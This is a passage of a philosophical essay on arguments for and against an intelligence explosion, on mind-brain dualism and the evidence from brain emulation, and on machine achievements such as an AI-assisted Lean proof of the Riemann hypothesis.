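With steady gains, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. When each gain is half the one before, it never passes 121.4. In the last column, the gains shrink more slowly and intelligence has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double and would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to increase a hundredfold. Diminishing returns could therefore make a singularity impossible or extremely slow, depending on how quickly the gains shrink.

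McDermott argued that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new system as exceeding its creator by at least a fixed amount, so the increases can't shrink to nothing. He is right about his definition, but it doesn't show that anyone will be able to build such a series. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences illustrated the difficulty with a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including the teaching of teachers. By Good's reasoning, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, presumably because a pupil's brain can only take in so much. AI designers may not face a similar limit, but the form of Good's argument doesn't guarantee that they won't.

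Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says they differed relatively little in design ability, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs "nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this comparison samples one moment, very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also objects that it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem fair. They leave the proportionality thesis without much support, though they don't show that it is false.

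Speed might compensate for diminishing returns. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if it were no cleverer than they were, it would be far beyond any human institution. But Vinge had already noticed a limit to what speed can do when he asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Unlike the dog, Chalmers's being starts with the ability to do physics.

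A system might also improve at abilities that don't lead to a singularity. Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* describes the discussion of Chalmers's argument where he said this. If Block is right, a system that became much better at programming might be no better at physics or politics. Chalmers agrees that this is an open question but points out that a superb programmer could still write a separate program for physics.

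Finally, intelligence may have a ceiling. If the energy available to any machine is finite, physics guarantees a ceiling somewhere, so a "singularity" in the strict sense, with intelligence going to infinity, probably can't happen. But Chalmers and Good need only a large increase in intelligence. A ceiling just above the human level would rule that out too, even if minds don't differ fundamentally from physical systems, so someone can say that a singularity "cannot" happen without holding the difference claim. However, nobody has shown that the ceiling is so low, or that returns diminish fast enough to have the same effect. For now, these objections support only the claim that a singularity might not happen.

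### Sceptics who expect human-level AI

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he has doubts about its growth from there. Inventors make the easy discoveries first, he argues, leaving the harder ones for later. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, the United States approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but each researcher's contribution to that progress fell eighteenfold.

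He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories take time to build, and some transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

To show how much depends on these obstacles, Thorstad examines a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improving.

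Growth in a system's intelligence, I, can be modelled without assuming anything about what minds are made of. Suppose that design effort is proportional to I. If the difficulty of improving the system stays constant, then dI/dt = kI and growth is exponential. If the difficulty falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = kI², and intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to I, it cancels the increase in effort, so dI/dt = k and intelligence increases by the same amount each year.

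Bostrom thought the history of computer hardware suggested that improvements get easier to make. Thorstad replies that it suggests the opposite, because the industry needed more and more research to keep up the pace. This is a good answer to Bostrom, but the same history also gives some support to the idea of a singularity. Progress stayed exponential for decades because companies kept adding researchers, and anyone who had built an AI researcher could add more by copying it.

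Thorstad's evidence about performance is less convincing. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers and Thorstad's fellow sceptic Toby Walsh acknowledge that whether intelligence is growing exponentially depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

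Thorstad concludes that a singularity "probably will not" happen. He says his arguments don't show that one is physically impossible, only that its supporters haven't met the burden of proof. He also sets a demanding standard for speed. Intelligence that doubled every two years would increase a thousandfold in twenty years, but he considers that too slow for what most writers mean by an intelligence explosion. Chalmers requires only that each step happen "within decades", so that pace would meet his standard.

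The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expects AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but still calls a singularity "improbable". He thinks people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at learning. For example, deep learning greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition did not improve deep learning; people had to do that. This point was strong when he made it but is weaker now that AI systems do some of the research. He also sees nothing special about the human level that would make it a tipping point, though he allows that some other level might be one.

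Walsh gives his own example of diminishing returns. If a system's intelligence starts at 100, rises by 50, and then rises by half as much each time, it goes to 150, 175 and 187.5 but never exceeds 200. His argument from computational complexity comes closer to a claim of impossibility, since no increase in computing power will let an ordinary computer solve the halting problem. But people can't solve it in general either, and a machine could become far more intelligent than people without solving it.

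Kevin Kelly has argued for two different conclusions. One, in *Thinkism*, is that an AI more intelligent than any human would not bring rapid change. Kelly imagines that such an AI appears on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He argues that thinking alone can't reveal how cells age, because that requires experiments, and experiments on living cells take time. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. He even suggests that people may look back one day and decide that the singularity has already happened. His examples suit medicine better than software, where a machine can run many of the experiments on other machines.

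Kelly is more sceptical in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He agrees with Chalmers that the space of possible minds is vast, but he expects AI to produce many different kinds of minds instead of minds superior to ours. He also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that calculators and search engines surpass people in some dimensions.

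Part of the essay resembles the difference claim. Kelly thinks only "very human-like wet tissue" could produce very human-like thought at a useful speed. He says growing such tissue would be expensive and that people can already make a human in nine months, but he doesn't say engineers could never grow it. He thinks the main advantage of machine minds is their strangeness. He calls a singularity "highly unlikely", with a probability "greater than zero".

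People may also decide against a singularity. Chalmers thinks this is the most likely obstacle, whether those who could build more intelligent systems choose not to or stop one another. FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI's capabilities, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said much the same later that day. At a slower pace, a singularity would not be fast, and a permanent halt would prevent it. Vinge doubted that any halt could last, because anyone who gave up an advance would leave it to a competitor. When Chalmers raised the question at the West Point military academy, his audience agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, for fear that another country would build it first.

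### Routes that begin with human minds

The claim that minds differ fundamentally from physical systems may not be enough to rule out a singularity. Only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence needs a computer with a mind of its own. In the other three, large networks might become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI, because in people "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He guessed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good computer could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

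Someone who believes minds are unique can accept all of this. In a team of a human and a computer, the human would supply whatever is special about minds, and the computer would add memory and speed. This would satisfy even Penrose, since the human could judge which of the computer's computations were useful. If enhanced people found better enhancements, intelligence could keep increasing even if nobody ever engineered a mind.

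Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks suggests how much the need for human work could limit progress. If people have to do a tenth of the design work and cannot work any faster, unlimited improvements to their computers make the team at most ten times faster. If they have to do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. More people could work in parallel, and brain enhancement might speed up their share. Chalmers suspects that any system with a biological core will eventually run into limits of speed and design, so enhanced brains would be at best a first stage. He expects later systems to do without the core, but if the difference claim is true, they can't. The claim could therefore make an intelligence explosion much smaller. To rule one out, defenders of the claim would have to show that the human share of the work can't shrink very far and that nobody can improve the way people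 do it.

### The form in which the premise is essential

One version of the case against a singularity holds that the process can never begin because nobody can build human-level AI. This version does need a premise like the difference claim. It must assume that no engineering method, including training, artificial evolution and copying a brain, can ever produce a system that matches people at the abilities needed to design better systems. A critic who claims only that no method will do this soon is making a forecast.

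This premise is about performance and doesn't include a reason why engineers must fail. A dualist might blame the soul, whereas Landgrebe and Smith blame the mathematics of complex systems. Chalmers rejects the premise despite his sympathy for dualism about consciousness. Proving whether the mind is physical would therefore not settle whether the premise is true.

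## What brain science says about a non-physical influence

If a soul influences the brain, as interactionist dualism claims, then at some point a neuron must fire, or fail to fire, when the physical conditions around it would have led to something else. Otherwise the soul makes no difference to what anyone does. Much of the evidence cited for or against the soul doesn't test this prediction. The table shows which observations could distinguish the main views.

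| Observation | Physicalism | Property dualism with no effect on behaviour | A soul that acts on the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain injuries and drugs impair thought | Expected | Expected | Expected, if the soul works through the brain |
| Brain signals reveal what someone is about to say or do | Expected | Expected | Expected, once the soul has acted |
| Neurons fire in ways that physical causes and chance don't explain | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
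| A complete physical copy of a brain behaves like the original | Expected | Expected | Not expected, unless the copy gets a soul too |

### The argument from causal closure

The philosopher David Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, states causal closure in a form that requires the physical cause to be immediate as well as sufficient. When someone raises an arm, for example, the muscles contract because of activity in the nerves, which results from activity in the motor cortex, and so on back. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* sets out Papineau's argument from this principle:

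1. All physical events have complete physical causes, which either produce them or fix their chances.
2. All mental events have physical effects.
3. These effects don't all have two independent causes.
4. Therefore, mental events are physical events.

In support of step 3, Papineau points out that a man could be shot and struck by lightning at the same moment, when either alone would have killed him. But if minds and brains were separate causes of the same actions, a coincidence like this would happen every time anyone acted. Epiphenomenalists reject step 2, and interactionists have to reject step 1.

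The word "immediate" in Papineau's definition excludes chains in which a brain event causes a non-physical event, which then causes another brain event. Some dualists think closure is weaker than this. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* argues that even the strongest plausible closure principles are consistent with some forms of dualism. But if the same kind of brain event always caused the same kind of non-physical event, engineers could predict the non-physical event's effects from physical facts alone.

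The case for closure is empirical, and scientists haven't always accepted that closure holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), Newton's followers accepted mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. Opinion changed in the twentieth century, after detailed research on nerve cells found no effects that required forces beyond those at work outside living bodies. This is good evidence against a large or frequent non-physical influence, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the researchers were mostly studying how cells work and had no reason to design their experiments to detect it.

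Physics provides some independent support. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll explains that experiments have confirmed the theory of the known particles and forces for energy transfers of up to 10¹¹ electron volts. The chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electron volts, a billion times below that limit, so the theory covers them. He argues that physicists would already have found any other field strong enough to affect a brain.

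That seems convincing for an undiscovered force of the usual type. However, particle colliders don't contain brains, so they couldn't reveal an influence that operates only where there is a mind. Carroll considers how such an influence might work. In standard quantum theory, the probability of a measurement outcome a is

p(a) = |ψₐ|²,

where ψₐ is a number that the quantum state assigns to the outcome. A dualist could replace this with p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ), where Mₐ is some mental feature of the situation. Carroll calls this a "wild modification" of physics and says its supporters should specify what M is, how it changes, and what the function f is. Without those details, an experimenter has little to test.

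Some dualists hope that quantum randomness gives the mind room to act without breaking any laws. *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws* (2024) is a recent proposal of this type. Papineau's objection is that quantum theory leaves individual outcomes open but fixes their chances. A mind that made a difference would have to change the chances, which would violate closure after all. (Penrose's quantum proposal doesn't face this objection, because he thinks the process he is looking for is physical.)

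### The older argument from conservation of energy

Descartes believed that nature conserves the total "amount of motion", meaning mass multiplied by speed. On that theory, a mind could change the direction of a particle in the brain without changing the total. Leibniz pointed out that nature instead conserves momentum, which depends on direction as well as speed, so a mind that changed a particle's direction would violate the conservation law unless something else offset the change.

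Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, put the modern version roughly as follows:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, brains would not conserve energy.
2. Brains do conserve energy, as a matter of physical necessity.
3. Therefore, non-physical minds do not influence brains.

If a brain conserves energy, any change in its energy equals the net amount that crosses its boundary. The total can still vary, because brains constantly take in energy from the blood and give off heat. Cucu and Pitts compare this to counting the people in a room. If nobody is born or dies there, the number changes only when someone goes through a door.

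Cucu and Pitts accept step 1 and reject step 2. They rely on a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918, together with its converse. Roughly, a system conserves energy if and only if the laws governing it are the same at all times. A mind that intervened at some moments and not at others would break this uniformity, so physics implies conservation only when and where no mind is acting. Cucu and Pitts also note that Leonhard Euler, who first formulated local conservation laws in the eighteenth century, firmly believed that souls act on bodies.

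This reply seems correct. As Pitts says elsewhere, anyone who expects conservation to hold in the brain without checking has assumed that dualism is false. But the reply commits dualists to the testable claim that brains sometimes gain or lose energy that did not cross their boundary. Nobody has reported measuring such a change. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, whom Cucu and Pitts quote, points out that the gains and losses might be too small to detect. If so, dualists can't cite them as evidence.

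Dualists could instead propose a mental force that conserves energy. Many Victorian scientists did, and the phrase "nervous energy" survives from the idea that the mind stores energy and later releases it. According to Papineau, such forces would have to follow strict laws, because otherwise nothing would ensure that they always returned the energy they took. A soul that followed strict laws would be easier for engineers to imitate than one that didn't.

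### The search for a first neuron

Cucu, in *Turning the Tables*, goes further and argues that neuroscience already favours dualism. He concentrates on actions that people start without any external cue. Neuroscientists have traced a typical sequence of activity from the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, through the front of the cortex and the areas that prepare movements, to the motor cortex, the spinal cord and the muscles. Cucu asks what makes the earliest neurons in the sequence fire faster. He knows of no study that set out to answer this, so he considers the possible physical causes himself:

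- **A stimulus from outside:** The experiments exclude these.
- **Hormones:** They generally act too slowly.
- **Pacemaker cells, which fire without any input:** Cucu doubts that the brain has any, and thinks they would be too regular.
- **Unusually fast molecules that knock a channel open:** These are too rare.
- **Quantum events:** They probably don't occur in the right pattern.

He concludes that no explanation that conserves energy looks plausible, which is what his form of dualism predicts.

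He is wrong about pacemaker cells. Many neurons in the brain fire without input, including some that drive breathing and several types in the basal ganglia, where his sequence begins. Their rhythm alone wouldn't explain why someone moves at one moment and not another, but other neurons can speed it up or slow it down. He also dismisses outside causes too quickly. A volunteer who moves a finger "whenever she likes" does so because she heard an experimenter ask her to.

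There also doesn't have to be a first neuron. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain's background activity continually rises and falls, and that this influences when a voluntary movement begins. Cucu replies that the mind might cause these fluctuations. That is possible, but activity that could have either origin doesn't support dualism. His stronger point is that nobody has a complete physical explanation of a voluntary action. To settle the matter, researchers would have to record everything that reaches the relevant neurons and check whether the neurons fire as expected from those inputs.

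### Injury, anaesthesia and electrodes

Doctors have long known that thinking depends on the brain. A stroke on the left side of the brain can take away a person's speech, and a large enough dose of anaesthetic removes consciousness until the drug wears off. Such cases rule out a mind that needs no help from the brain, at least during life, but not a soul that uses the brain as its instrument, because damaging or drugging the brain would also limit what such a soul could do through it.

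One weakness of the piano comparison is that a pianist with a broken piano can still think about music. If the soul did the reasoning and the brain only supplied the senses and muscles, a drunk person should reason normally and only have trouble expressing it. But people who have sobered up don't usually remember thinking clearly while drunk. A dualist can reply that the soul needs the brain for reasoning too, but this leaves less for the soul to do as the brain's share of the reasoning grows.

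The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, who has performed more than 7,000 operations, thinks the medical evidence supports dualism. Mind Matters' *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* summarises the case that he and Denyse O'Leary make in *The Immortal Mind* (2025) and applies it to AI. Part of the case concerns people who live with much less brain than usual. Some people born without a cerebellum live fairly normal lives, and some children born without most of the cerebral cortex are conscious. These cases show that some parts of the brain are less essential than people might think. But children who lack most of the cortex usually have profound disabilities, so they are poor evidence that abstract thought is possible without it.

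Egnor also cites operations in which surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. The patients keep a single personality. However, when experimenters showed a word only to the right half of a patient's brain, the patient often reported seeing nothing, yet used the left hand to pick out the object the word named. The surgery therefore divides some of what the patient knows, but philosophers disagree about whether it also divides the mind.

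The best-known argument comes from Wilder Penfield, a twentieth-century neurosurgeon who stimulated the brains of more than 1,100 conscious patients with electrodes during surgery. He could trigger memories, emotions and hand movements, although patients would say that he had moved the hand and they had not. According to Mind Matters, he could never make a patient reason, reflect or choose, and seizures never produced reasoning either. Penfield and Egnor infer that abstract thought and free will don't come from the brain the way movement does.

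A simpler explanation is that an electrode excites a small patch of tissue all at once, whereas a chain of reasoning probably needs many areas to be active in a precise order. Mind Matters unintentionally supports this explanation by remarking that outside stimulation of a computer's hardware leads only to malfunctions. Applying a current to a computer's circuits at random wouldn't make it add two numbers, though nobody doubts that its arithmetic is a physical process. A purely physical reasoner could therefore respond to Penfield's electrodes just as his patients did. Egnor also observes that surgeons can locate the area that moves the hand when someone writes an equation, but not the area responsible for understanding it. That may be because understanding depends on many parts working together and so has no single location.

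Near-death experiences would be better evidence if they showed a mind working without a brain. Mind Matters says that about 20 percent of people who recover from "clinical brain death" report such experiences, and that some describe events they could not have seen or heard. Doctors reserve "brain death" for a condition from which nobody recovers, so the article presumably means that the heart had stopped. Investigators would need to know that the experience took place while the brain was inactive, rather than shortly before that or during recovery. They would also need to rule out lucky guesses and details that the patient learned later. Even then, they would have shown that minds can exist without brains, which is a separate question from what machines can do.

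### Reading intentions from neural signals

Surgeons have implanted electrodes in people who can no longer speak, and programs can turn the signals into text or a synthetic voice. Similar implants let paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm. The signals must therefore contain a good deal of information about what the person is trying to say or do. But the electrodes are usually in areas that control movement, near the end of the sequence that Cucu describes, so a soul could have acted earlier and the program would still decode the result.

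Brain activity that precedes a conscious decision is a problem for some dualists. In experiments that Benjamin Libet published in 1983, electrical activity built up in the areas that prepare movements before volunteers reported deciding to move. Itzhak Fried and colleagues later recorded individual neurons there and found that a few hundred were usually enough to predict a movement before the person was aware of deciding. If the soul acts at the moment of conscious decision, it seems to act too late to start this activity. A dualist can reply that the soul acts before the person notices, or that people are bad at timing their own decisions. Both are possible, so the experiments count against the view that the soul acts at the moment people report deciding, but they don't refute other versions of dualism.

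### Copying a worm

Chalmers's argument for human-level AI relies on brain emulation, which would also be the most direct test for a non-physical influence. If software reproduced all the physical workings of a brain and behaved like the original, a soul would have added nothing to the original's behaviour.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the obvious animal to start with because it has only 302 neurons. Scientists have been trying to simulate it for more than 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours, but nobody has a faithful emulation of the whole animal. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still describes building a model of the worm up from its molecules, wiring and neurons as something for researchers to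 attempt.

People have long failed to copy the workings of a roundworm's 302 neurons, at least partly because a wiring map doesn't show the strength of each connection. It also leaves out the chemical signals that travel outside the connections, which matter a great deal in the worm. Dualists have little reason to cite this failure as evidence, because hardly any of them think that a roundworm has a rational soul. If a brain without one is this hard to copy, difficulty in copying a human brain would not be evidence of a soul.

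### The fruit fly model of 2024

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had more success with the fruit fly. They started from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, which other researchers had made by photographing thin slices of one fly's brain with an electron microscope. They treated every neuron in the same simple way. Its voltage v changes according to

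dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T,

where g is the input from other neurons, V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and T is 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. Each time a neuron fires, it raises or lowers g in the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of connections. Shiu and colleagues took almost all the numbers from the map and earlier experiments, and adjusted only one, the strength of a single connection.

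When researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a computer model of a fly's brain, a neuron that helps extend the proboscis fired every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. The response therefore depended on the particular wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with living flies. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91 percent held. One large experiment somewhat inflates this figure. In it, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about ten of them. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87 percent. The researchers acknowledge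 the problem and report that, without this experiment, 84 percent of the predictions held.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

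The failures had physical explanations too. One type of neuron, Usnea, affected feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it communicates partly through small proteins that the model leaves out. When they blocked a gene that neurons need to process these proteins, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. Other errors probably arose because the model's neurons are silent until something activates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

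### Flies with bodies

On 3 September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map, made with Google's help, of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), and includes the nerve cord that connects the brain to the body.

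Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had trained on one music track, couldn't handle others, and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible learning program contributed so much to the fly's performance that its wiring was irrelevant.

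In a more careful attempt in March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but this looks like Shiu's figure, which measures something else. The fly can't form memories, because its connections never change.

In November 2026 Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that links the wiring map to a digital body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (ScienceNet, 2026) reports that his team connected each of the 96 leg muscles to the neurons that make it contract, and also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those in living flies. Activating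 the same neurons while it walked forward made it turn. The model relies on machine learning as well as the map, so its success doesn't show that wiring alone is enough.

These results leave less room for a hidden influence in flies. But they have little bearing on the view of a dualist like Egnor, who thinks the brain controls perception, movement, memory and emotion, and that only reasoning and free will go beyond it. He could expect the emulation of a fly to succeed completely.

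### How far this is from a human brain

The neuron counts below come from the work of Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Compared with a fruit fly | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | 1/470 | Full wiring map, and models of specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 1 | Several full maps, and models of feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 500 times | A wiring map of part of the visual cortex |
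| Human | About 86 billion | 600,000 times | Simplified simulations of nearly the right size, which copy nobody's brain |

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human map would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will approach $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map within a budget of about $100 billion. Most of the money goes to checking the maps. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost $7–21 billion.

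A map also leaves out how the neurons behave, and researchers can't yet record that in enough detail for any whole brain. They also don't know which details an emulation needs. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the way connections change with experience may all be important, and most models omit them. While models leave out so many of the brain's physical features, the failure to emulate a human brain is not evidence of a non-physical influence.

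That could change as the models improve. Suppose researchers could emulate human perception, movement and memory accurately, but the emulations always failed when they had to reason or make a choice, however much physical detail the researchers added. That would be strong evidence for a view like Egnor's. If the emulations reasoned as well as the people they copied, he would have to either give up the idea that human reasoning needs anything beyond the brain's physical workings or suppose that the emulations had souls too.

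## What machines have done that was said to be impossible

Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain, but they have an easier way to test the claim that minds differ fundamentally from physical systems. Defenders of the claim often name an ability that they say only a special kind of mind could have, and engineers can try to build a machine with that ability. One success refutes the claim that no machine can do the task, while one failure is only weak evidence that the task is impossible for machines.

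Many such claims are too vague to check, but the four in the table are specific enough to check by observation. Dreyfus's comes from *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and Larson's from *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| Critic | What the critic thought computers could not do | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1972 | Translate language in context, recognise varied and distorted patterns, or solve open-ended problems that need insight | Trained networks do all three |
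| Penrose, 1989 and 1994 | Match the insight of human mathematicians | An AI model, guided by a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Larson, 2021 | Find good explanations by learning from data | An AI system diagnosed hard cases far more accurately than physicians who had no reference materials |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 and 2026 | Hold open-ended conversations and cope with situations unlike their training data | Chatbots pass short Turing tests, and AI models have found proofs that were not in their training data |

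### Skill, intuition and the body

Dreyfus was criticising the programs of his day, which stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. He argued that rules can't capture skill, because nobody can apply a rule without first judging whether it fits the situation. A programmer can add a second rule for when to use the first, but then the second rule needs a third, and so on. People escape this regress because they are already involved in a situation and can see what matters in it. Dreyfus thought a program lacked this involvement and so could not escape the regress.

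In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people stop relying on rules as they gain skill. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor names, while an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about the speed. In a test they describe, the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers, at about one a second, while playing a slightly weaker opponent at five seconds a move. He more than held his own, although the adding can have left him little attention for working out moves. The brothers concluded that experts respond to a position because it resembles others they have met.

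They were largely right about rule-following programs, as the Cyc project later showed. But the argument rules out intelligent computers only if computers can do nothing except apply rules that somebody has stated, and trained networks don't work that way. A network trained on photographs of cats recognises a new cat because it resembles the earlier ones in ways nobody has listed. The chips underneath still follow exact rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but none of those rules describe cats.

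A machine may not need intuition to win at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

When Dreyfus reissued his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that his objection to rule-based programs did not apply to neural networks, but he now doubted that networks would generalise as people do unless they had bodies, needs and emotions like ours. Networks without any of these have since learned to translate, describe photographs and hold conversations, so he was wrong at least about how much they could do.

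Physical skill still seems harder for machines than many intellectual tasks, which is some evidence on his side. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that people can read a hundred manuals about driving in a screw and still not know what it means until they feel the forces in their hands. Robots fitted with sensors can detect forces too, and robots are improving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is too unreliable for practical work but surprising for a system that wasn't designed to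 control robots.

### How Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

and extends to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly ½.

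Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains what the hypothesis means for prime numbers. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, independently of the others, we could calculate the expected number of primes up to n. Under the hypothesis, the actual number differs from this by little more than the square root of n. Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,630 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is about 130, well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

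AI systems had been solving open problems for six months before the proof. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. Alberto recounts that a public OpenAI model proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in July. The user had told it to work for at least eight hours, but it produced a proof after one. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released hundreds of other results in October.

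In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself", although the attempt led to another new result. Within three months, it was clear that this failure did not show a lasting limit.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. It descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but m times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions, then

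m × N ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

The limit gets tighter as the multiplicity m increases. But mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge played a substantial part in the work, according to his account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem, and Claude found ways to make the method work there. They replaced multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested using √X steps in the chain for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in an area of mathematics where he says he has little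 mastery. The work took about six weeks and began with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October.

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". Lean's logic is richer, but the principle is the same, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

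The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis correctly expresses what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The whole library compiles without errors. Dozens of people had confirmed this.
3. The theorem that Alpöge's code proves is exactly that version of the hypothesis.
4. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof.

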